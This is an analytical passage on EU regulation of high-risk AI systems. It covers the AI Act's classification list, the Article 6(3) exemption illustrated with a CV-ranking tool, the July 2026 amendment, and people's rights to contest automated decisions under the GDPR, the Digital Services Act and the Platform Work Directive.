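For its 2021 proposal, the Commission's impact assessment compared known uses of AI against criteria much like those now in Article 7(2). According to Recital 52, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the original list of high-risk uses and later changes to it rest on the same methodology and criteria, which take into account both the severity and the probability of harm. Contestability therefore influenced the tiers, but at the level of whole categories of use. Recruitment clearly qualifies as high-risk on these criteria, because employers have more power and knowledge than applicants, who can rarely opt out without giving up the job.

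In the Commission's proposal, every system with a listed use was high-risk. The Council and Parliament both had to agree to the proposal, and both thought this went too far. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed to exclude systems whose output was "purely accessory" to the decision. In June 2023 Parliament proposed that a listed system should be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify the authorities, who could object.

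The two proposals roughly follow the two axes of the German matrix. The Council's test measured how much the decision depends on the software, while Parliament's measured how severe and how likely the harm is. The final exemption in Article 6(3) combines the two tests. It covers listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence the outcome. Neither institution proposed testing whether the person concerned could challenge the result.

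### Certainty or fit

A fixed list lets a supplier look up its obligations before it sells anything, without knowing whether a given customer's recruiters are overworked or how that customer handles complaints. The supplier also can't lower its tier by choosing favourable scores. Rejected applicants or their lawyers can check the classification without seeing the supplier's internal assessment.

A drawback of the list is that it sometimes puts systems in a tier that doesn't match their risk. A CV tool that a café uses to choose between 12 students for a Saturday job is in the same tier as one that a company uses to reject 50,000 people a year. The landlord's ranking tool is outside that tier. Case-by-case assessment, as Novelli and colleagues propose, could correct both problems, but it would require many judgements about severity and dependence, and suppliers would make most of them about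 their own products.

The case for a list is strongest for duties that the provider has to meet before the sale, such as documenting the tool and checking its training data, because these have to be the same for every customer. The case is weaker for the employer's duties, because the employer knows, and can change, how people can contest its decisions. A law could keep the list for providers and still require more of deployers, such as employers, that leave people without any recourse. The Act's tiers don't do this.

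### How many systems are high-risk?

The 2021 impact assessment estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Two German studies tested the proposal on real systems before legislators agreed on the final text.

In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), Hauer, Krafft, Zweig and colleagues worked with experts in computer science and law to classify AI products and projects from a collection that Plattform Lernende Systeme maintains. Under the Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, only about 30% would have faced any regulation, and the rest were low-risk. The researchers note that the collection isn't a representative sample, and they often couldn't tell whether a provision applied.

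In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the Munich-based organisation appliedAI examined 106 AI systems used in company functions such as marketing, production and human resources. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but couldn't classify the other 40%. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%, and even the lower figure is above the Commission's range.

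The unclear cases are more troubling than the high-risk ones, because legal certainty is the main argument for a fixed list and specialists couldn't place two systems in five. Both studies predate the final Act, which has different wording and an exemption that neither study could test. Some uncertain cases will have become clearer, but the exemption has probably created new ones.

The share of systems in each tier is also a poor guide to the share of people affected. A single credit-scoring system may assess most of a country's adults, while a hundred other systems each sort parts in one factory. A better measure would also count the decisions each system influences.

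### What the 2026 amendment changed

The July 2026 amendment left the uses in Annex III and the criteria in Article 7(2) unchanged. The main change for listed uses was a 16-month delay, and products got a one-year delay.

The late standards mattered because a provider that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements, so providers had good reason to wait. European Parliament Research reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

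The guidelines on classification were late too. The Act required the Commission to provide them, with examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk, by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft for feedback on 19 May, with adoption to follow after further consultation. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so even the adopted guidelines won't be binding, and a supplier that relies on one of their examples could still lose in court.

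For some applicants, the delay could last much longer than the official dates suggest. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that was on the market before the requirements started to apply to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explained that having one unit on the market by then is enough to exempt later identical units. If a supplier sells the first copy of its CV tool in November 2027, it can still sell identical copies in 2031 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but systems for private employers have no such deadline.

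Some transitional protection is fair, since a supplier can't easily rebuild a finished product. But this version rewards suppliers for leaving old tools unchanged. If a supplier discovers that its tool marks applicants down for career gaps, fixing the problem might require a substantial redesign, and the tool would then have to meet all the high-risk rules. In 2031, two applicants could face equally biased tools, and the Act's high-risk duties would protect only the one assessed by the newer tool.

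## The exemption for systems that do not shape the decision

Some software with a use on the high-risk list does little more than file documents or book appointments. Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets the supplier keep such software out of the high-risk tier if it doesn't affect the substance of a decision. The exemption is open only to systems that are high-risk because of their use, so software that counts as a medical device doesn't qualify. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that if a system does qualify, none of the high-risk duties apply to the supplier or its customers.

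### Influence instead of harm

According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a listed system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". In *Recital 53*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the legislators explain that a system lacks material influence if it has no effect on the substance of a decision, and therefore none on the outcome, whether a human or a computer makes the decision.

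The word "including" seems to leave room to exempt a system that influences decisions but could do little harm, and the recital mentions such systems too. The Commission's reading leaves almost no room for them. A supplier has to meet at least one of four conditions about what the system does, and there is no separate assessment of how much harm it could cause. The café's tool for choosing a Saturday worker therefore can't qualify on the ground that little is at stake.

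A high-stakes setting doesn't rule out the exemption either. Legislators wrote in the recital that narrow procedural tasks carry only limited risks, which don't grow in a high-risk setting. They took a similar view of preparatory work and gave translating initial documents as an example. That view is hard to accept for an asylum claim. If software mistranslates a date in the applicant's statement, an official who can't read the original may see a contradiction and stop believing her, so the mistake could decide the case even though the software assessed nothing.

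### The four conditions

The supplier needs to meet only one of the four conditions. The Commission wants all four read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The examples below follow the recital and the draft guidelines.

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as more or less useful |
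| (b) Improving finished human work | Improving the tone of a letter that an official has written | Replacing an official's decision with a substantially different one |
| (c) Detecting patterns or deviations | Pointing out that a teacher's marks depart from her usual pattern | Proposing a new mark based on past marks |
| (d) Preparatory task | Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the claim |

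Procedural and preparatory tasks overlap, but preparatory work happens before an assessment begins, while a procedural task can also come during one. Software that does either loses the exemption once it starts to evaluate. It can remain exempt if it puts documents into fixed folders, but not if it sorts them by how useful they look, because that influences what the official reads.

Suppose an official wrongly refuses a benefit. Under the condition on improving finished work, software that makes the refusal letter more polite is exempt, but software that spots the mistake and proposes granting the benefit isn't, because it would change the claimant's legal position. The Commission does let exempt software flag errors or contradictions in finished work, so the supplier could have it point out the mistake and leave the correction to the official. This keeps the decision with a human, but it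 also rewards the supplier for making its software less helpful.

Of the four conditions, pattern detection allows software the most influence, and it is the only one that mentions human review. The software can compare a completed assessment with earlier ones, and a human may then change the assessment because of the comparison. The Commission expects the reviewer to go back to the evidence behind the original assessment, and the software has to supply details of the discrepancy as well as flag it.

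### Profiling rules out the exemption

A system that profiles people can't use the exemption, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling, as defined in EU data protection law, is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it needn't involve any judgement or prediction. Customs software that estimates the risk of a consignment from its container number, route and payment method isn't profiling anyone, because it evaluates goods.

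The rule also covers people who aren't waiting for a decision. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses software to find departures from its usual recruitment decisions. This could count as pattern detection, but the exemption is unavailable because the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A tool that looks for bias in anonymised records of past hiring can qualify. This gives suppliers a good reason to anonymise their data, though anonymising makes it harder to identify which recruiter is responsible for any bias.

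### Three versions of the CV tool

Suppose the supplier of the CV tool offers a basic version that only reads CVs in different formats and puts their contents into a searchable database. The Commission lists a nearly identical product among its examples of exempt systems. It describes the work as a narrow procedural task but cites the letter of the condition for preparatory tasks. The mismatch hardly matters, because meeting either condition is enough for exemption.

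The exemption is reasonable if recruiters still open the CVs, but less so if they only search the database. If the tool fails to record a required qualification for eight of 400 applicants, a search for that qualification will miss them, and recruiters will not know to look for them.

The difference between exempt and high-risk tools is also small. The Commission treats a tool as high-risk if it searches CV databases and websites and draws up a shortlist using a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience and technical skills. A recruiter who types the same criteria into the exempt database also gets a list of names. The Commission may be thinking of tools that judge how well a candidate matches the criteria, but in its example the recruiters set the criteria in advance.

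A version that flags duplicates would probably also be exempt, since the recital gives duplicate detection among large numbers of applications as an example of a narrow procedural task. The draft's employment examples don't include a duplicate checker, but the draft does describe one for visa files. That software may mark exact duplicates as long as it doesn't hide documents, rank them or assess anyone's credibility. A CV tool should therefore leave both applications where the recruiter can see them. If it discarded the later one, the recruiter would judge the applicant without seeing her corrections. If it marked people down for applying twice, it would be evaluating their behaviour, which is profiling.

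The version that ranks applicants would not qualify for the exemption even without the bar on profiling, because a score or rank is an evaluation, which none of the four conditions covers. The Commission gives the example of a tool that produces rankings, such as a top five, that recruiters can review or override. The tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. An appreciable influence on the process is enough, even if the tool doesn't determine who gets the job.

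### Splitting a tool into modules

A supplier might try to avoid this result by dividing the ranking tool into parts. One module extracts work experience from each CV, another compares it with the job description, and a third ranks the candidates. The extraction module would probably be exempt if the supplier sold it alone.

The Commission would assess the three modules as one system, because together they influence the decision. The extraction module would lose its exemption, even though its code hasn't changed. The Commission applies the same principle to AI agents that work through linked actions. This is the right approach, since otherwise almost any scoring system could escape the high-risk tier by being split into small clerical tasks.

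Separable parts of a system can keep the exemption if they don't feed into the evaluation. For example, the supplier could add a module that finds interview times in the recruiters' calendars. The Commission exempts interview scheduling because it is purely logistical, even when the software also records that a candidate needs a sign language interpreter.

The principle is easiest to apply when one company sells all the modules. If an employer buys an exempt extraction tool from one firm and connects it to a scoring module from another, the combination is high-risk. The two firms may not know that it exists, and the employer could unexpectedly become the provider of a high-risk system.

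### Human checks in the Act and in the matrix

A proper human check can lower a system's class in the German matrix, but under the Act it serves only as evidence for the exemption. One of the Commission's exempt examples is a tool that checks an applicant's claimed membership of a professional body. The tool returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and staff follow up any problem. Their involvement supports the supplier's claim that the tool performs a narrow task. That claim would be much weaker if the tool automatically rejected every unconfirmed applicant.

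Another of the draft's examples, software for applicant background checks, shows why requiring a human check isn't enough. The software labels some applicants as high risk, and the employer may move them down the list before the human review begins. A supervisor can classify this software without visiting every employer to see what the reviewers do.

The drawback is that even an excellent human check doesn't exempt a system that profiles people. Suppose recruiters read all 400 CVs, choose 40 applicants, and only then run a ranking tool to look for strong candidates they have missed. The tool can add names to their list but can't remove any. Applicants are probably better off with the tool, but it is still high-risk because it profiles them. An employer put off by the duties might drop the tool and never find the candidates its recruiters missed.

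An assessor using the matrix could distinguish this employer from one whose recruiters start from the top of the ranking. But the lower class would be justified only while this employer's recruiters kept reading every CV first. In a busy month they might start with the ranking, and the supplier wouldn't know. A class that depends on a check is also open to the circularity problem. The Commission's approach is safer for a product that a supplier sells to many employers, but the matrix is more accurate for software that one agency builds and runs itself, because the agency controls both the software and the check.

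The exemption can also be more lenient than the matrix. The Commission accepts that software may be exempt if it finds incomplete forms and starts returning them to applicants. In the Network's example of a similar check, automatic letters without human review increased dependence. Under the Act, an on-screen warning and an automatic letter could both be procedural. The exemption would become hard to defend only when the software's result led to a rejection, and by then a claimant might already have spent weeks trying to find out which document was missing.

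The two approaches are consistent on preselection. The Commission withholds the exemption from visa software that filters out or hides documents. This fits the Network's concern about cases that nobody reviews, since officials can't correct mistakes they never see.

### What the supplier has to record

The supplier decides whether its system qualifies and doesn't need approval to sell it. The supplier has to write down its assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see it. According to the Commission, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose, the listed use it matches, which condition it meets and why, and why it doesn't profile people.

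The supplier must also register the system in an EU database. The original rules, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, required a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and a list of the member states where the system was available. The July 2026 amendment removed both requirements. The entry must still include contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the exemption condition the supplier relies on, as the European Commission's *Annex VIII* shows.

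According to the EU amendment, registration is still crucial for supervision and public accountability, but its content should be more proportionate. The shorter entry saves suppliers little work, because they still have to write the full assessment and could have copied a few sentences from it, and outsiders lose more than suppliers gain. A rejected applicant who looks up a tool can find out that its supplier relied on the condition for narrow procedural tasks, but not why. A supervisor in Portugal can't tell from the entry whether anyone sells the tool there.

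artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80* sets out what happens if the supplier is wrong. A national authority with sufficient reason to think that a system is high-risk has to evaluate it, and can order the supplier to comply by a deadline. It can fine a supplier that misses the deadline, or one that misclassified its system in order to avoid the rules. A supplier that made an honest mistake therefore gets a chance to correct it before any fine. That is fair, but it also means that a supplier with a weak case risks little by claiming the exemption, unless the authority can show that it meant to evade the law.

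### The dispute over self-assessment

Civil society groups attacked the exemption while legislators were still negotiating it. In *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), the European consumer organisation BEUC and 117 other groups blamed corporate lobbying for the change. They objected that companies subject to the law could decide whether it applied to them. Another letter, Statewatch's *Civil society calls on legislators to ensure the AI Act upholds the rule of law*, pointed out that public authorities could exempt their own systems too. Its signatories thought this would undermine legal certainty and lead to arbitrary uses of power.

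The final law answers part of this criticism by denying the exemption to systems that profile people. The joint statement that Aszódi (2023) posted for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, includes credit assessment and the monitoring of students among its examples of high-risk uses. Systems that assess whether people will repay a loan almost always profile them, so their suppliers can't lawfully claim the exemption. The rule probably excludes most of the software that would do serious damage if its supplier claimed the exemption falsely.

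However, the final law has weaker advance checks than one of the versions the groups were criticising. As Amnesty International (2023) noted, Parliament's text would have given a national authority three months to respond to a developer's notification. Under the final law, the supplier can start selling the system once it has registered it. An authority can still overrule the supplier later, so the charge that companies decide alone is too strong. But the authority needs a reason to examine the system, and the shortened database entry gives it less information.

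Some self-assessment is unavoidable. Even under the Commission's original proposal, suppliers had to decide whether their products matched the list. Outsiders can check that decision fairly easily, since an advertisement for a recruitment tool shows what the tool is for. It is much harder for them to check whether the tool materially influences decisions. Two suppliers could sell nearly identical products, one as exempt and the other as high-risk, and applicants would have no way to tell which classification was right. Employers could compare database entries, as the Commission encourages customers to do, but they have little reason to challenge an exemption that also frees them from duties.

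Suppliers can object that the Commission reads the exemption too narrowly. The Act refers to significant risk, yet under the Commission's reading the café can't argue that its tool poses none. A supplier of recruitment software may also struggle to tell a searchable database from a shortlisting tool. The café argument is stronger as a reading of the law than as a reason to change it, because letting suppliers judge how little harm their own products do would greatly widen the loophole that the groups feared.

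The Commission can adjust the four conditions without new legislation. It may add or change a condition if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete one if similar evidence shows that protection requires it. No change may lower the overall level of protection. Useful evidence will take time to gather, because the exemption, like the other rules for listed uses, doesn't apply yet.

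The guidelines will come sooner. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended its consultation on the draft by a month, to 23 July 2026, and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The company, which sells compliance software, expects supervisors to start from the Commission's reading, so a supplier that departs from it would need to show them well-reasoned documentation.

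## Rights to contest a decision after it is made

In EU law, most of the power to contest a decision comes from rights that don't depend on the risk tiers. Each applies under its own conditions, such as when no human made the decision or when it came from an online platform. The AI Act adds some rights that depend on the tier, but none entitles anyone to a new decision. A rejected job applicant, for example, can't demand a second look at her CV just because the tool that ranked it is high-risk.

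### Decisions without a human

The broadest right is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since 2018. The article protects people against decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals give as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

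Organisations may make such decisions only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, she can have a human intervene, state her point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards, so they vary from country to country. The German taxpayer's right to object, for example, comes from national tax procedure.

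The organisation normally has a month to respond to a person's request for review. The GDPR has no detailed rules on how thorough the review must be, and it doesn't expressly bar the reviewer from using the same software again. The German Network's guidelines for public agencies are stricter and call for a human to review the substance of the decision without the AI system.

Because the right to contest covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an employer that adds a human to the process may take that right away from applicants, even if the human adds little. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That standard is sensible, but an applicant who receives a two-line rejection can't tell whether the employer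 met it.

In the earlier example, an employer ranks 400 applicants and reads only the top 40 CVs. No human considers the other 360, so Article 22 very probably applies to them. The applicant ranked 41st can therefore demand human intervention, but the one ranked 40th, whose CV a recruiter read and rejected, probably can't.

The employer would also need a legal ground for rejecting 360 people automatically. Consent is a weak one, since an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse. On the contract ground, the 2018 guidelines accept that a business with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to sift out irrelevant ones. That argument is much harder to make with 400 applications, because a recruiter spending three minutes on each CV could read them all in 20 hours. If automation wasn't necessary, the employer shouldn't have made the decisions that way at all, even if applicants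 could appeal.

### When a score is already a decision

Many organisations buy a score from another company and then make the decision themselves. In the *SCHUFA Holding* case (C-634/21), a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from Schufa, the German credit bureau. The applicant asked Schufa how it had arrived at the score. Schufa described its method in broad terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

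In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that had referred the case said that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection, because the German credit agency Schufa could otherwise have said that it decided nothing, and the lender could have said that it didn't know how the score was calculated.

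The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, rely heavily on this reading in a joint opinion of February 2026. They recall that an organisation can infringe Article 22 even if the person concerned never invokes it. An authority can therefore act without waiting for an objection, which matters for people who don't know that software rejected them.

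Under the ruling, a borrower can contest her score with Schufa, but the lender still decides on the loan and doesn't have to reopen her application if the score is corrected. The judges also didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. A lender that refuses 95% of people with low scores presumably meets the test, but it is unclear whether one that refuses 60% does.

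For the CV tool, the ruling matters most if an outside service scores candidates and sells the results to employers, because an applicant could then challenge the service as well as the employer. An employer that runs the tool itself is responsible for both the score and the rejection. If recruiters almost always followed the ranking, applicants in the top 40 could still argue that their scores were decisions, but this would extend the ruling beyond its facts, which involved two separate companies.

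### What the organisation has to explain

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation for their personal data and, where it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check. The company that ran the check wouldn't explain it properly.

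In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, an employer might tell an applicant that she ranked 200th but would have ranked 35th if the tool had counted her two years of freelance work as experience. She could then point out that her CV describes that work on the second page.

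If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to an authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against that of the person affected. National law can't automatically exclude the explanation whenever a trade secret is involved. The judges also said the explanation should help people state their view and contest the result, since those rights are hard to use without understanding why software turned them down.

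This explanation of the logic is generally required only when Article 22 applies, so an applicant may not get it if a recruiter genuinely assessed her CV. She can still ask for a copy of her data, probably including her score, and have factual errors corrected.

If the employer ignores her, she can complain to the data protection authority. In January 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian who had sent the country's authority 77 complaints in about 20 months (C-416/23). The court held that an authority can't treat complaints as excessive because of their number alone and must show an abusive intention. It added, as the EDPB and EDPS note, that member states must give authorities enough resources to handle the complaints they receive. The authority must also tell her the outcome of her complaint, and she can go to court if she hears nothing for three months.

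### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act's remedies include a right to complain and a right to an explanation. Two duties on deployers could help people use these rights.

Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, the supervisor that enforces the Act, if they have grounds to think someone has infringed the Act. The complainant doesn't have to be affected, and the system doesn't have to be high-risk, so a trade union or a competitor could complain about the CV tool. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision. Unlike the GDPR, Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision on her own case.

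The right to an explanation under Article 86 depends on the system's risk tier. It covers people affected by a decision that a deployer based on the output of a listed high-risk system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

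Article 86 doesn't contain the word "solely", so an applicant in the top 40 can use it even though a recruiter read her CV. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it is mainly useful as a supplement to the GDPR for decisions that involve both people and software.

The right to an explanation doesn't include a right to a new decision. If the employer tells the applicant that the tool ranked her 40th and gave little weight to her foreign degree, and that the recruiter preferred candidates with more experience, it has done what Article 86 requires. She can argue that her degree is equivalent to a local one, but the employer doesn't have to act on her argument. If the explanation suggests discrimination, she can use it as evidence for a claim under another law, which may lead to compensation long after someone else has started the job.

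Under Article 26, deployers that use a listed high-risk system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that they are subject to it. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

The other duty is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Before using most listed systems, public bodies and private providers of public services have to describe who could be affected, what harm could result, what they will do if harm occurs, including any arrangements for complaints, and how humans will oversee the system. Deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance have to do the same. A city that uses the CV tool would have to think about complaints in advance, but an ordinary private employer wouldn't. The assessment doesn't give even the city's applicants an individual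 right.

### Which of these rights apply now

The GDPR rights apply now. The timing of the AI Act rights is more complicated because the Act was amended in July 2026. Parliament had approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Notice under Article 26 and the impact assessment under Article 27 are among the postponed rules on high-risk systems, so for listed uses they start on 2 December 2027.

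Articles 85 and 86 are in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. People can already complain about, for instance, a banned practice or a chatbot whose users aren't told it is a machine. A complaint that the CV tool breaks the high-risk requirements would be premature, because those requirements don't apply yet.

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The article has taken effect, but the rules that classify a listed system as high-risk haven't. An employer can therefore argue that it owes no explanation before 2 December 2027. That is probably the better reading, although it oddly leaves people with a right they can't yet use. The employer might also argue that the right never applies to a tool that was on the market before that date and hasn't changed significantly.

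### Appeals against online platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, gives people a right to appeal as well as an explanation. It has applied in full since February 2024. Users can appeal if a platform such as a social network removes their post, makes it harder to find, suspends their account or stops them earning money from it because they allegedly broke the law or the platform's rules. Someone who reported a post can also appeal if the platform decides to leave it up.

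The appeal has two stages:

1. The user has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Suitably qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform can't decide them solely by automated means. If the complaint gives it sufficient grounds, it has to reverse its decision without undue delay.
2. The user can take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. She doesn't have to complain to the platform first, and she chooses the body. It normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases.

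Platforms have to engage with the outside body in good faith, but its decisions don't bind them. A platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and usually can't recover its own costs from the user if she loses. Most small firms are exempt from these rules.

The first stage fixes two weaknesses of Article 22. A user can appeal whether a moderator or a program removed her post, and the platform has to reverse the decision if the appeal is well founded. She can also appeal when little is at stake, such as when the deleted post was a joke.

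### Human review for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive (2024) covers people who work through digital labour platforms, such as couriers and drivers who get their jobs from an app. A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt theirs.

The Platform Work Directive covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and discuss it with a human contact person. If the platform restricts her account or refuses to pay her, it must give written reasons. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account.

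She can then ask the platform to review the decision, and it has to send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform has to correct it or, if that is no longer possible, offer adequate compensation. It also has to take steps to prevent similar decisions, including, where appropriate, changing the automated system or no longer using it. This last duty addresses a weakness of individual appeals, which otherwise leave a bad rule in place for the next person.

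A courier has weaker rights if she thinks the platform's decision was unwise rather than unlawful. The platform must answer her properly, but it doesn't have to change the decision.

### Strong rights in a low tier, weak rights in a high one

Because these rights have their own triggers, a person's power to contest a decision can be the reverse of what the tier suggests.

A social network's software might wrongly delete a user's holiday video. Content moderation isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the software is in the lowest tier. The user still gets reasons for the decision, a free appeal that staff supervise, and a reversal if she is right, and she can take the dispute to an outside body.

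Suppose hospital software misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it. The software is high-risk as a medical device, but the patient can't rely on Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers listed uses and not regulated products. Nor can she rely on Article 22 of the GDPR if the radiologist made a genuine decision. She can complain to an authority under Article 85 of the AI Act, seek a second opinion, or sue under national law, but the Act's high-risk tier doesn't give her a way to have the scan read again.

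Some of this difference has a reasonable explanation. The high-risk rules for medical devices aim to prevent errors because an appeal does little for a patient whose missed cancer has had a year to spread. Platforms make too many minor decisions for anyone to check each one in advance, so correcting them afterwards makes sense. That explanation doesn't work for hiring, where an error is serious enough to put the tool in the high-risk tier and a prompt second reading of the application could often correct it.

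### The CV tool under each right

The table shows the position of someone whom an ordinary private employer rejected after using the ranking tool.

| Right or duty | Trigger | Status in December 2026 | Gap for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human intervention and challenge (GDPR, Article 22) | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | Applies | Probably lost if a recruiter genuinely assessed her CV |
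| Access to data and an explanation of the logic (GDPR, Article 15) | A request; for the logic, generally a decision under Article 22 | Applies | The employer needn't reconsider |
| Complaint to an authority (AI Act, Article 85) | Grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act | Applies, but the tool's high-risk duties don't | No ruling on her own rejection |
| Explanation of a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Significant decision based on a listed high-risk system | Probably unusable until 2 December 2027 | No new decision |
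| Notice (AI Act, Article 26) | Listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about people | From 2 December 2027 | She learns that the tool exists, but not what it did |
| Impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | Mainly public bodies and public services | From 2 December 2027 | Her employer is exempt |
| Platform appeal (Digital Services Act) | Platform restricts content or an account | Applies | Rejecting a job application isn't such a restriction |
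| Human review (Platform Work Directive) | Automated system takes or supports a decision about a platform worker | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | She doesn't work through a platform |

Only Article 22 of the GDPR gives a job applicant anything like an appeal, and she has to know that it applies. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions covered by that article, but an employer that believes its recruiters make all the decisions won't think it has any to disclose. Until the AI Act's duty to notify people takes effect, she may therefore never learn that nobody read her CV.

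Freelancers may have stronger rights to contest a decision than people applying for permanent jobs. A graphic designer who gets her contracts through a labour platform could ask it to review a decision that cut off her access to jobs. If she applied for a permanent post at a design studio and the same software ranked her too low for anyone to notice her, she would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

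### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. This package is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act.

The Commission wants to replace the right "not to be subject to" an automated decision with a list of the cases in which organisations may make one. The three existing grounds would remain, but a solely automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if it could be made with human involvement.

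The Commission justifies the proposal on grounds of legal certainty. A human could make almost any decision that software makes today, so a strict reading of "necessary" could leave the contract ground almost unusable. Under the proposed recital, the fact that a human could make a decision wouldn't stop an organisation from automating it. If several automated methods were equally effective, the organisation would have to use the least intrusive.

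The EDPB and EDPS welcome the clarification and agree that a merely theoretical human alternative shouldn't rule out automation. But they want the law to stay worded as a ban, so that a decision "shall not be based solely on automated processing" unless an exception applies. They also want a recital to confirm that individuals can still invoke Article 22 as a right. According to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* press release, the changes need clarifying to be "meaningful and legally sound".

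Campaigners are more hostile to the proposal. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that it would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, likewise accuses the Commission in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) of abandoning the general ban to make automated decisions easier.

The change from a ban with exceptions to a list of permitted cases matters less than these critics suggest, since an exhaustive list still forbids all other cases. It still matters, though, because courts tend to read exceptions to a ban narrowly and might read a list of permissions more generously, as the EDPB and EDPS fear.

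The more important disagreement is over what an organisation has to compare. Under the Commission's recital, it would choose between automated methods. The EDPB and EDPS would call an automated decision necessary only if no equally effective and less intrusive method exists, "automated or not". The difference could be decisive for the employer with 400 CVs, which would compare one ranking tool with another under the Commission's version but would also have to consider 20 hours of reading CVs under the authorities' version. The employer would presumably reply that a method so much slower isn't equally effective. Neither version makes clear how much extra time or money an employer has to accept.

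The proposal would leave some other limits in place. The EDPB and EDPS point out that, whatever happens to Article 22, Article 6 of the GDPR also requires that processing personal data on the basis of a contract be necessary. They cite *HTB Neunte*, a 2024 ruling in which the Court of Justice interpreted that requirement strictly. An applicant would lose some protection against automated rejection but would keep the rights to human intervention, to state her view and to contest the decision.

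Another part of the package could make such a challenge harder to prepare. The Commission would let organisations treat a request for data as abusive if it is made for purposes other than data protection. An applicant who requests her score to contest a rejection arguably has such a purpose. The EDPB and EDPS oppose this, citing a 2023 ruling that people may use the right of access for other aims and don't have to give reasons. They would accept a test based on abusive intention, such as an evident wish to harm the organisation. That test is much better, because a rejected applicant who wants to know why she was rejected isn't abusing her right of access.

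Member states' governments have moved some way towards the critics' position. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council compromise that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. A later draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), described Article 22 as a right again, but kept the Commission's point that a decision can be automated even when a human is available. It also made abusive intention the basis for refusing data requests. Governments could still change that wording before they settled their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October.

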